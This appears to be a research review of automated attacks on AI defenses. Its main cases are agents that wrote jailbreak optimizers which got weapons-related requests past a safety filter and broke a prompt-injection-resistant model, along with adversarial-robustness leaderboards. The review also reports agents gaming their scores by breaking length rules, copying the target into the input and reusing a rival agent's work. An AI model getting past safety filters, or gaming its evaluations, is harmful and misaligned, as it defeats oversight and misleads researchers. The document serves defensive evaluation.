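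At these prices, a designer could run an agent on every draft of a defense, and a conference could run one on every submission. An agent that breaks a third of the submitted defenses would save reviewers a lot of work. A designer learns much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, particularly if the agent never got the code running.

### Stronger agents and newer defenses

These figures are old for this field. In March 2026, the results page still listed only GPT-4o, o1, two versions of Claude Sonnet, and a combination of Claude and an OpenAI reasoning model. The conference paper adds Claude Opus 4, from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a run with a 2026 model, so 37% is best read as a lower bound on what current agents can do on this benchmark.

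There are good reasons to expect a large improvement. In 2025, language-model agents failed most often at handling unfamiliar code, the skill at which they have since improved most visibly. The strongest 2026 models can turn some known bugs in web browsers, operating systems and other real programs into working exploits, even with common protections switched on. This evidence is indirect, because models have many more public examples of software exploits to learn from than of attacks on image defenses. Agents that are better with code may still fail to recognize a misleading gradient or replace an inconsistent objective.

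The agent in *Claudini* writes general attack algorithms and starts with working code, so it doesn't have to do the step where AutoAdvExBench's agents failed most often.

For recently published defenses, the nearest evidence comes from work on prompt injection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers several types of defense for web-browsing agents. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page and knows how the defense works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to its weights or gradients. It can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and refine the attack separately for each defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) also adapts its attacks to each defense, but its attacker is strictly black-box, so it can't start from the code.

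In these tests, the attacker can start from a short description of the defense or from the defense's responses, much as the search program did when Nasr and colleagues gave it the details of MELON. It doesn't have to repair an old repository, find a missing gradient or work out which lines of code matter. Success is evidence that a program can adapt an attack to a known rule, but an agent attacking an image defense from its code has to find the rule first.

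## Whether automated attackers invent or recombine

The agents in *Claudini* received working code, a score and a library of earlier attacks, so they could focus on making a better attack. They succeeded, and the researchers kept every version, which makes it possible to see how much of the improvement was new.

### The loop and the score

The researchers borrowed a method called autoresearch, which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. In most experiments the agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It started with 33 published attacks, most of them descendants of GCG, and the score of each. It then repeated four steps:

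1. Read the existing attacks and their results.
2. Write a new attack algorithm as a Python program.
3. Run the program with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Look at the score and decide what to try next.

People stepped in only if the agent cheated or got stuck. The agent wrote programs that search for a suffix to add to a prompt, rather than writing the malicious text itself.

The score was the token-forcing loss, which measures how far the model is from producing a target text that the researchers chose:

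$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the suffix, $c(x)$ is the whole prompt including the suffix, and $t_1$ to $t_T$ are the tokens of the target. $p$ is the probability the model gives each target token, given the prompt and the preceding target tokens. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the target. The reported losses appear to be averages per token. If so, a loss of 0.12 means the model typically gives each target token a probability of about 89%, and a loss of 2.12 means about 12%.

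### Results on two defended models

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is a filter from OpenAI that reads a safety policy and a message, reasons about them, and labels the message safe or unsafe. The agent developed its attacks on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The strongest published attack, I-GCG, got 19 of the 40 past the filter (48%). The best attacks from two independent runs of the agent got 30 and 32 past it (75% and 80%).

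During development, I-GCG had a lower loss on the training request than the agent's best attack (0.02 versus 0.13). On new requests, I-GCG's loss rose to 0.91, while the agent's attack rose only to 0.23.

In the other experiment, the target was ten random tokens and the suffix was the entire input. Random tokens have no meaning for an attack to exploit, so the researchers expected this task to measure only the quality of the optimizer. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B, then Gemma-7B, all small models. The researchers then used its algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. Other automated attackers have also broken this model. Each of 50 documents contained an instruction to print "Hacked", followed by a 20-token suffix. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on 100% of the documents, compared with 82% for the best published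 attack after tuning.

Printing one word is an easier goal than making an agent send an email or move money. The attack also worked directly on tokens, so some of its suffixes might break into different tokens if someone typed them as text.

An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reported that the agent's attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the filter, compared with at most 10% for the baselines, and 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 56%. The agent's attacks led in both versions, but the size of the lead evidently depends a good deal on the test conditions.

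### More than tuning

Published attacks often run with settings that haven't been optimized for the task, so an agent could beat them just by adjusting those settings. To test this, the researchers used Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, on the 25 best published attacks, with 100 trials for each. Optuna uses earlier results to select the next settings to try, but it can't change the algorithm. Its lowest loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 1.41. The agent beat that on its sixth attempt and eventually reached 0.12. The agent's gains also carried over to new targets, while Optuna's later gains did not.

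The tenfold improvement over Optuna is a result for Qwen-2.5-7B, and the comparison is less one-sided on other models. Averaged over new targets on five models, the agent's best algorithm had a lower loss than the best tuned attack (1.85 against 2.51). On Llama-2-7B, however, a tuned version of GCG did better than the agent's algorithm (3.05 against 4.49), although the agent had used that model during development. On Gemma-2-2B, a published attack with its default settings beat all of the agent's algorithms that the researchers tested.

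### Where the improvements came from

The best algorithm from the random-token run combines two published techniques, ADC and LSGM. ADC replaces each token of the suffix with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Because the weights can change smoothly, ADC can optimize them by gradient descent, and it gradually pushes each mixture toward a single token. LSGM shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through certain layers so that the rest has more influence. LSGM was originally used with GCG, but the agent used it with ADC.

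With some tuning, this combination reached a loss of 0.54. The later improvement to 0.12 came from a milder form of LSGM, more tuning, and summing the losses that ADC had averaged, which is equivalent to changing the learning rate. At least 87 of the 124 versions in that run changed only settings.

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same combination in a separate run and retuned the same three settings. The researchers suspect that the combination is a local optimum, better than its close variants but perhaps not better than more distant ideas. Both agents also started from the same library, which would make them likely to find the same pair. But two runs of Opus 4.6 against the filter ended with quite different algorithms.

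The researchers found new ideas mainly in the ways the agent restarted a stalled search. After every 3% of its computing budget, the best attack on the filter takes its best suffix so far, replaces up to five tokens at random and searches again from there. This technique, iterated local search, is a textbook optimization method, so it was new only to this kind of attack. In the random-token run, the agent tried a related idea, replacing tokens at random after a period without progress. This reached a loss of 0.37, much worse than tuning had already achieved.

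To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, the researchers repeated the Qwen experiment with GCG as the only attack supplied. The best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. Even Opus 4.6's result relied partly on published work, because the agents had internet access and it found a published method for speeding up GCG, then downloaded the small extra model the method needs. The strongest of the published attacks had a loss of 3.78 at default settings, so an agent that starts from one attack can outperform the other published attacks at their defaults, but it does much better with a good library of attacks.

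*Claudini* calls the resulting algorithms novel in its abstract, but its discussion reports no fundamental novelty. The paper suggests that the experimental setup may be responsible. Each experiment was a complete attack run that ended in one score, whereas a human researcher would test partial ideas, examine why a search had stalled and build intuition about the problem. The paper therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

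The agent's instructions make this explanation more plausible. The agent had to produce an optimizer with a lower loss at every step but didn't have to come up with a new idea, and combining proven parts is a safe way to lower a loss. But the researchers didn't test a looser setup, so the explanation is still a guess.

Agents show the same pattern in other kinds of research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks and, after manual review, counts only three as novel. The three came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0 rather than from higher-performing models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares 219,655 ideas from agents with human papers in the same research areas and finds the agents' ideas more concentrated.

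The three novel solutions came from seeing the task in a different way and contained no new techniques. Breaking image defenses by hand required something similar, since the attacker usually applied an old technique after seeing what the defense depended on. Agents may need this kind of originality more than new optimizers, and 1.2% is a low rate for it.

*AutoRISE* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In this system, a coding agent rewrites the program that generates attacks on language models. The agent did worst when it could change only settings, better with a library, and best when it could rewrite the whole program. *AutoRISE* attributes this to "qualitatively new moves" that the narrower versions could not express. Like the Optuna comparison, this result shows that freedom to write code helps. But a higher success rate doesn't show whether a move was new to the field or only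 unavailable to the restricted agents.

### Better scores without better attacks

Some of the agents' most original work raised the score without improving the attack. In the first run against the filter, Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to score well, and began each run from the best suffix of the previous one. About half of the 189 versions from that first run came from this phase.

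| Shortcut | Agent | Loss in development | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a lucky random start | Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | Did not help on new requests |
| Start from the previous best suffix | Opus 4.6 | 0.03 | Did not help on new requests |
| Copy the target into the starting input | GPT-5.5 | 0.09 | Loss of 0.04 on new targets, but weak at prompt injection |
| Build on a rival agent's solutions | GPT-5.5 | Not reported | Researchers stopped the run and rewound it |

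For comparison, the best legitimate loss in the same filter run was about 1.2. Anyone who looked only at the development score would have chosen a useless algorithm over a good one.

Testing on held-out requests exposed Opus 4.6's shortcuts, because a suffix that suits one request rarely suits another, but it would not have exposed GPT-5.5's shortcut, which was to put the target itself into the starting input. GPT-5.5 did this within eight attempts, as the input had room for 15 tokens and the target had only ten. The shortcut works for any random target because a model readily repeats text in its input, and it scored better on new targets than any legitimate algorithm. The researchers told the agent to stop and left the shortcut out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the tuned published attacks. Testing on new examples of the same task can therefore miss a shortcut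 that testing on a different task reveals.

*Beyond Final Scores* also reports that agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to produce a valid new approach. Encouraging agents to try unusual things will probably lead them to find more loopholes too, so someone has to check which of their results are valid.

### The objective came from people

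In every *Claudini* experiment, people chose the target text. For the filter, this choice relied on an insight about the defense. The filter normally reasons before it gives a verdict, so the researchers wrote a target with empty reasoning and the verdict "safe". The agent only had to find better ways to make the filter produce that text.

The researchers also removed most other objectives from the library so that they could compare the optimizers alone. These objectives, found in several of the published attacks, discourage refusals, give extra weight to the first word of the answer, or use another model to judge the output. The agents could still use a different loss to guide a search, and Opus 4.6 tried at least two, but the token-forcing loss always determined which algorithm was best.

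Such a loop can't correct a wrong objective. If the agent had attacked the image defense with dummy classes using the usual loss as its score, it would have found ever faster ways to make images that the defense still classified correctly. If the score had been the defended model's accuracy, the agent could in principle have discovered the right objective, but accuracy doesn't change when an attack gets closer to working and still fails. Anyone setting up an automated attack often has to choose between a score that is always right and one that shows partial progress.

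People still adapt the objective when they attack particular defenses for language models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, modifies GCG's loss to build adaptive attacks on a defense that works on a model's internal representations.

Whether automated attackers invent or recombine is the main disagreement about what *Claudini* means for defenses. If the tools for breaking most defenses already existed in 2020, an agent that can combine every published tool overnight may not need to invent anything, but it may still need someone to notice what to use those tools on. *Claudini* tests only the ability to combine tools. It calls autoresearch an automated form of adaptive attack, but the agent never saw Meta-SecAlign while developing the algorithms that broke it. The attack was therefore not adaptive by Athalye and colleagues' definition. It succeeded because the defense could not withstand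 a strong general optimizer.

### An agent aimed at one defense

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later used the loop to attack a specific defense against prompt injection, which they describe in *Heads of Security*. The team includes several of the researchers who worked on *Claudini*. A language model has many small components called attention heads, each of which determines how much the model draws on earlier parts of the input. The defense gives every head a learned gate that can reduce its attention to untrusted text, such as a web page.

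GPT-5.6-Sol started with the best attack from *Claudini* and had 50 rounds to improve it against the defended model, using six examples. The selected version succeeded on three of the six. It was then tested on 200 other cases from two benchmarks to measure how much computation it needed to reach a 50% success rate.

| Benchmark | Undefended model or SecAlign version | Model with gates | Increase |
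|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2.2–2.3 × 10^16 operations | 6 × 10^16 | About 2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | 0.85–0.95 × 10^16 operations | 3.0 × 10^16 | 3.2 to 3.6 times |

The gates increase the compute this attack needs about threefold, but they don't stop it. The agent again had to lower the loss on a target text, and the selected attack combines a continuous search with a discrete one, the kind of combination *Claudini*'s agents produced.

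An expert might have started by looking for a way around the gates. AttnGCG, one of the attacks in *Claudini*'s library, already rewards suffixes that attract the model's attention, which seems a natural idea to try against a defense that restricts attention. The threefold increase measures how well the defense holds up against a better optimizer for the standard objective. The increase might be larger or smaller for an attack with a new objective.

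Shilov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections. With the defended model set to medium reasoning, only 3.2% of the attacker's training attempts succeeded, so it had few rewards to learn from. Its attacks then worked on 3% of new cases, compared with 10% for an attacker trained against SecAlign. With the defended model set to reason less, 40% of training attempts succeeded, and the attacker became the strongest against the gates at that setting, with a 36% success rate. Training can build on partial successes but works poorly when there are almost none, which is when a new idea would be most useful.

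### Asking for an explanation first

*Claudini*'s agents had to lower a number but didn't have to understand why an attack worked. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to make understanding part of the task. One agent first states why an attack should work, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. A second agent then writes the attack, and a third compares the explanation with what the target did. The system keeps an explanation if it has been confirmed at least three times, failures don't outweigh the confirmations, and at least one attack caused real harm in the test environment.

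The system attacked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running three different models, and collected 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. One explanation is that a series of edits can be harmless one at a time but together remove a security check. With one attempt allowed on each new case, attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

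But on DTap, one of the three benchmarks, the new attacks did slightly worse on average than the ones that came with the benchmark, even though nobody had adapted the DTap attacks to these targets.

Two further results suggest that the explanations had some substance. Removing the conditions described in them lowered the attack success rate on another benchmark by 41 points, about 14 more than the best general-purpose defense did. When Mao and colleagues removed the agent that regularly checks the collected explanations for gaps and for gaming of the score, success during development fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new cases fell by almost 18 points. As in *Claudini*, the development score was a poor predictor of which attacks would work on new cases.

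Whether an explanation can be reused is a closer measure of what Tramèr and colleagues meant by insight than a lower loss is, but it doesn't show whether anyone had thought of the explanation before. The targets were also general-purpose agents rather than published defenses with a hidden design flaw.

### A minimum bar

*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at minimum be tested against attacks of this kind, and that nobody should believe a claim of robustness if the defense fails. The argument doesn't depend on agents being inventive, because a defense that a new combination of old attacks can break is weak whether a person or an agent combined them.

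The cost is modest for a research group. One run used five data-center graphics cards and a subscription costing between $20 and $200. With GPT-5.5, an experiment on random targets took about 19 minutes, so 100 would take about 32 hours. The researchers want to hold new attacks to the same standard by having their inventors compare them with tuned versions of old attacks.

However, the test requires the attacker to have the model's weights, a score that shows partial progress, and a separate task on which to check the winning attack. A designer who tests her own defense also chooses the target text and the number of rounds, and can unintentionally make the test too easy.

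Automated attacks should get stronger over time even if agents only recombine existing algorithms, because each run adds its own to the library. The researchers have published theirs, and GPT-5.6-Sol began its attack on the gated model from the best algorithm an earlier agent had written.

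## Whether defenses overfit to the standard attacker

People who design defenses can download a published attack, run it on every version of their defense, and publish the version that scores best. If a whole field relies on the same attack, scores against it may rise faster than robustness does.

This can happen in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

A designer can train or tune a defense against the known attacker. In an extreme case, some of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD. A designer who keeps a setting because it improved the AutoAttack result is also fitting the defense to AutoAttack, though slightly and much less directly.

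Selecting defenses by how well they withstand an attack can mislead even if no designer has ever run that attack. Every attack overstates the robustness of some defenses more than others, so the defenses at the top of a ranking tend to be ones that the attack tests badly.

A defense can also contain something the attack can't handle, such as randomness, masked gradients, or an optimization that runs each time the defense classifies an image. The defense's score would then be wrong even if no other defense existed.

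### A leaderboard without a real leader

An example with invented numbers shows how large an effect selection alone can have. Suppose that one hundred defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 40%, and that the standard attack overstates each defense's accuracy by a random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 points. Most of these errors are small, but about one in fifty is above 20 points. The average defense appears to have a robust accuracy of 45%.

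To find the expected error of the leader, sort the hundred errors from smallest to largest. For an exponential distribution, the smallest averages 5/100 of a point, the gap from there to the next averages 5/99, and so on up to the last gap, which averages 5 points. The largest error is the sum of all these steps:

$$5\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{99} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) = 5 H_{100} \approx 5 \times 5.19 \approx 26$$

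$H_{100}$ is the hundredth harmonic number. The leader appears to have 66% robust accuracy, although it is no better than the other 99 defenses. The leader would appear to have about 55% with ten defenses and about 77% with a thousand.

Real defenses differ in true accuracy, so part of a real leader's margin is genuine. The result also depends heavily on the size of the errors. If the errors averaged a tenth of a point, the leader's score would be only half a point too high. So a leaderboard can be trustworthy despite selection if its attack's errors are small for every defense on the list.

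### How RobustBench limits the errors

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, tries to meet this condition by restricting which defenses can enter. A classifier must have gradients that are generally nonzero, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not run an optimization loop while classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) argue in *RobustBench* that defenses which break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a mathematical guarantee.

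The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than relying on the figures that a defense's designers report. They also invite other researchers to attack the listed models, partly to keep new defenses from overfitting to AutoAttack. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a separate column.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The maintainers added the warning because of a k-Winners-Take-All model on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Using 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of one reduced that model's accuracy to 7.4%, from 18.5% under AutoAttack.

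For the top three CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 version of the paper, the lowest known robust accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. Errors that small would make the selection effect negligible. But the lower figures came from adding one more gradient-based attack to AutoAttack, and both could miss the same adversarial examples.

The leaderboard's rules exclude some kinds of defense, so it provides no evidence about them, a limitation Croce and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard is therefore partly due to the exclusion of defenses on which it does badly.

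The rules also admit some defenses that AutoAttack evaluates poorly. The dummy-class defense that Yu and colleagues broke seems to satisfy all three rules, yet AutoAttack overstated its accuracy by at least 29 points. The Square Attack warning would probably not have helped, because all of AutoAttack's components had the same wrong goal. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks. It also reports that AutoAttack can be very effective against randomized ensembles, so the rule against randomness probably excludes some defenses that AutoAttack could test properly.

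Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, raise a different objection to the benchmark, that AutoAttack's images are easier to detect than those of two other attacks. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and applied a simple detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the network's internal features. AutoAttack, the Carlini and Wagner attack and DeepFool all fooled the undefended network every time. The detector missed 0.3% of AutoAttack's images, 41% of Carlini and Wagner's and 47% of DeepFool's.

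Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because its changes are so easy to detect. This is a weak objection to RobustBench, which measures only whether an adversarial example exists within the limit. The result matters more to designers of detectors. The detector in this study looks nearly perfect when tested only with AutoAttack, but two older attacks that search for the smallest possible change get past it almost half the time. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, so an attacker who knew about it might get past it even more often.

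### Defenses that optimize while they classify

The largest errors appear among defenses that RobustBench's third rule excludes. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of these defenses, each of which runs an iterative procedure on every input. Some try to clean the image before an ordinary network classifies it, and others adjust the network itself. The table compares the earlier CIFAR-10 results with the new ones and with the accuracy of the same network without the defense.

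| Defense | Earlier result | New result | Network alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| One-step purification | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
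| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The closed-loop figures use a smaller limit of 2/255. The earlier figure comes from rerunning the designers' test, for which they had reported 50%.

The earlier results were about 22 points too high on average, with errors ranging from 5 to more than 50 points. Errors this large make a ranking unreliable. Adaptive Denoising Purification falls from second place to sixth, and four of the defenses make their networks less robust.

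Anti-Adversary has the highest score in both columns, but it can't make the network more robust because it almost never changes the network's answer. It alters each image to make the network more confident in the answer it would already give. This flattens the loss, which deprives PGD of a useful gradient, and it also misleads Square Attack, which relies on the network's scores. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, left 66.6% accuracy with or without the defense. Adversarial images made on the undefended network lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

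A misunderstanding about AutoAttack weakened two of the other evaluations. SODEF and the reversal method were tested on images that AutoAttack had generated against the underlying network, not the defended one. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original by default, and because the underlying networks were already fairly robust, most of the images were unaltered. For the reversal method, AutoAttack appeared weaker than a single older attack, leaving 67.8% accuracy compared with 63.8%, which should have made the designers suspicious. The table gives the older attack's figure, which was still too high because they had run that attack only on the underlying network too. When Croce and colleagues attacked SODEF in the same way but also kept the unsuccessful perturbations, its accuracy fell below that of the underlying network alone.

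So these nine cases don't show that anyone tuned a defense to AutoAttack. The designers often used attacks that were weak or badly matched to their defense, and the iterative procedures obscured the weakness. The strongest attack varied by defense, but all the main components came from earlier work.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense from 2024, is a cleaner test of AutoAttack because its designers ran AutoAttack on the full defense and relied on the result. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They also argued, persuasively, that their network behaves as robust networks often do. If someone starts with a blank image and changes it without limit until the network classifies it as a cat, the result has recognizable cat-like features.

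The defense makes several copies of an image at different resolutions and adds random noise. It then takes predictions from several layers of one network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores and uses the third-highest result as the final score.

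Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the designers' released code and attacked it in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also replace CrossMax with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
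| Also average over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second adaptive one left accuracies of 10.9% and 13.6%. Each test used only 100 images, so these figures could be off by several points, but AutoAttack's error on CIFAR-10 was far larger, at about 50 points.

The biggest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' predictions while making the adversarial images, then testing those images on the real defense. This worked better than attacking the real defense directly, so CrossMax was masking the gradients. The defense's randomness also hid adversarial examples, and averaging over up to 100 draws helped remove its effect.

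A simple check would have raised doubts earlier. The check involves retraining the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the designers' original attack, which found one only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defense, and they say such work consists mainly of applying known methods rigorously. The designers hadn't released larger versions of the defense, some of which use adversarial training, so these results don't cover them.

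The first version of the evaluation had a bug. Its attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's pixel limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes were up to ten times larger than the limit allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defense. An automated attacker needs the same kind of check, because an attack that exceeds the limit can appear to break any defense.

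### Adversarial training as counter-evidence

The network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on PGD examples in 2017 has held up well, although training directly against a known attack should be the worst case of overfitting. AutoAttack, published three years later, lowered the network's published accuracy by only three points. In the 2021 version of the RobustBench paper, the best attack on this network beat the second-best by 0.03 points, and the second-best beat the third by 0.04.

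Researchers have tested so many new attacks on this network that Croce and colleagues suspect some have overfitted to it. If so, its record is even more impressive, since attackers had years to tune their methods to it and still gained very little.

The difference from FGSM training probably comes from how the training examples are generated. PGD takes several steps and searches for new adversarial examples each time the network changes. If the network learns to resist one set of perturbations, the next round searches for others. FGSM takes a single large step, so a network can learn to make that step useless while adversarial examples remain close to the original input. Training against a weak attack causes the same problem in more complicated defenses, such as ME-Net.

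The test-time defenses provide similar evidence. Five of the nine used networks that were already robust, and those networks kept between 49% and 67% accuracy under the new attacks, whatever happened to the added components. The best models on RobustBench in 2021 still used variants of PGD training, with additions such as extra data. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have broken all defenses that have no mathematical guarantee, with the one notable exception of adversarial training.

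This shows that training against a known attacker needn't produce a false result, at least when the attacker is strong and keeps adapting to the network. Adversarial training still isn't a complete solution, because a network that classifies 87% of clean images correctly but only 44% of attacked ones is easy to fool, and the evidence covers only small pixel changes of the kind used in training.

### Attackers that know the defense and attackers that only iterate

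The same problem is less settled in language-model research, partly because researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an attacker defense-adaptive if it knows how the defense works and uses that knowledge, and iterative-adaptive if it queries the defended model, looks at the response and revises its attempt. An attacker can be both, but a program that revises its text 250 times may still have no information about the defense beyond what the responses reveal.

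Knowing how a defense works can make a large difference to an attack. The genetic search that Nasr and colleagues ran against MELON gained 19 points when they gave it a description of the defense. The search was already iterating without the description, so the gain came from knowing the defense.

PIPETTE trains agents to resist prompt injection by teaching them to check whether the data they have just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves a goal the user authorized. In their threat model, He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense. But their strongest tests use two search programs, including the genetic search from Nasr and colleagues, with the public prompts and no information specific to PIPETTE.

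PIPETTE does well against these programs. On 40 tasks, the genetic search's success rate fell from 70% to 5% (two successful attacks) with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, and from 92.5% to 10% (four) with GPT-OSS-20B. However, the model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier model Nasr and colleagues used. He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget may succeed more often. An attacker who knew about the agent's second check could also try to make the malicious action look like part of the user's request, but the reported tests don't establish how well that would work.

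A defense's designers can also write the attack themselves. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) study attackers who hide instructions in one tool's description so that an agent misuses another tool. They built the attack, added versions designed to mislead two rival defenses, and then proposed Tool-Guard, which separates suspect tools from the rest while the agent plans. They report that Tool-Guard also withstands adaptive variants of the attack. Their knowledge of the defense gave them an advantage over a ready-made search program, but they also had a reason to want the variants to fail.

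These papers can't show how common either practice is in 2026. Athalye and colleagues' definition requires an adaptive attacker to use everything known about the defense, but these papers show that a paper can report tests against "adaptive" attackers without having tested one that does.

### When a more successful attacker makes a worse teacher

He and colleagues also tested what a model learns from an automated attacker. They used two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful prompt injections, and then trained agents to resist them. PISmith was the more successful attacker on Qwen3-4B, breaking 69% of the training tasks compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. The agents then faced three attacks not seen in training. The most effective of the three succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against agents trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's examples, compared with 27.5% against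 those trained on RL-Hammer's.

Their explanation is that a trained attacker finds one trick that works and rewords it thousands of times. For example, it may keep telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. The defended agent learns to resist that trick and little else. The attackers received rewards for variety, but these measured differences in wording, which an attacker can produce by changing a few words or adding irrelevant text.

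The comparison is suggestive but small. PISmith's examples produced the weaker agent in three of four settings, but the largest difference, 20 points, is only eight of the 40 test tasks, and the other three are one or two tasks each. He et al. say they haven't established that narrow training attacks are the only cause.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to withhold an attack until designers have finished their defenses. In the invented example, suppose someone retests the 66% leader with a second attack whose errors have the same distribution as the first attack's but are independent of them. Reporting the lower of the two results would cut the expected error from 26 points to about 5, giving the leader a score of about 45%.

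The order of testing matters. If the leaderboard runs both attacks on all hundred defenses and ranks them by the lower result, the new leader appears to have about 53%. The second attack is now part of the selection, so its errors affect which defense ranks first. Publishing a held-out attacker therefore makes it a less independent test, because designers will start using it to choose between drafts.

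Independence is the harder condition to meet. Held-out attackers should differ in the information they use. RayS exposed Anti-Adversary because it needs neither gradients nor scores. Another attack that relied on scores might have failed as Square Attack did. The two search programs used to test PIPETTE both have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

Another remedy is to replace the standard attacker regularly. RobustBench's maintainers plan to replace AutoAttack if a new attack with no settings to tune consistently beats it on many models using similar compute. They have collected more than 80 models in a common format, so retesting old entries is practical. Each replacement limits how long designers can tune defenses against the same attack, but the ranking is still based on the old attack until it is replaced.

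With language models, researchers can keep updating the attacker by training it alongside the defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between updating an attacker that writes jailbreaks and updating a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B. As in adversarial training on images, the attacker keeps adapting to the latest defender.

Training against the larger of two attackers lowered the success rate of prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which differ from the attacks in training, the success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep a model's word choices more random, but neither solved the problem.

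An earlier method of training attacker and defender together reached 10.3% on the same jailbreaks with the same base model. An attacker can try something new at every step and still repeat itself, but this narrowness isn't inevitable. He et al. had some success by rewarding their attacker for strategies that its earlier successes didn't explain. With the same reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, agents trained on these attacks had a worst result of 20%, compared with 27.5% and 47.5% for agents trained on attacks from the two older attackers. But they ran only one round, so the attacker never had to find weaknesses in the improved agent.

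The last remedy is an agent that builds a new attack for each defense. This addresses the third mechanism most directly, because an agent can read the code, see that a defense uses randomness or CrossMax, and adapt the attack. The nine test-time defenses suggest that the necessary methods mostly exist already and that the main task is to choose and combine them. An agent would be useful here even if it succeeded on only some of the defenses where AutoAttack fails.

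Designers could overfit to an agent too. Its attacks may vary from one run to the next, which makes it harder to defend against a particular attack, but it may have much the same weaknesses every time. The agents in AutoAdvExBench never found the right repair when gradient masking defeated PGD. A designer who tested a hundred drafts of a defense against such an agent and published the one that held up best would repeat the leaderboard example within one laboratory, and that draft might well be the one with the most misleading gradients.

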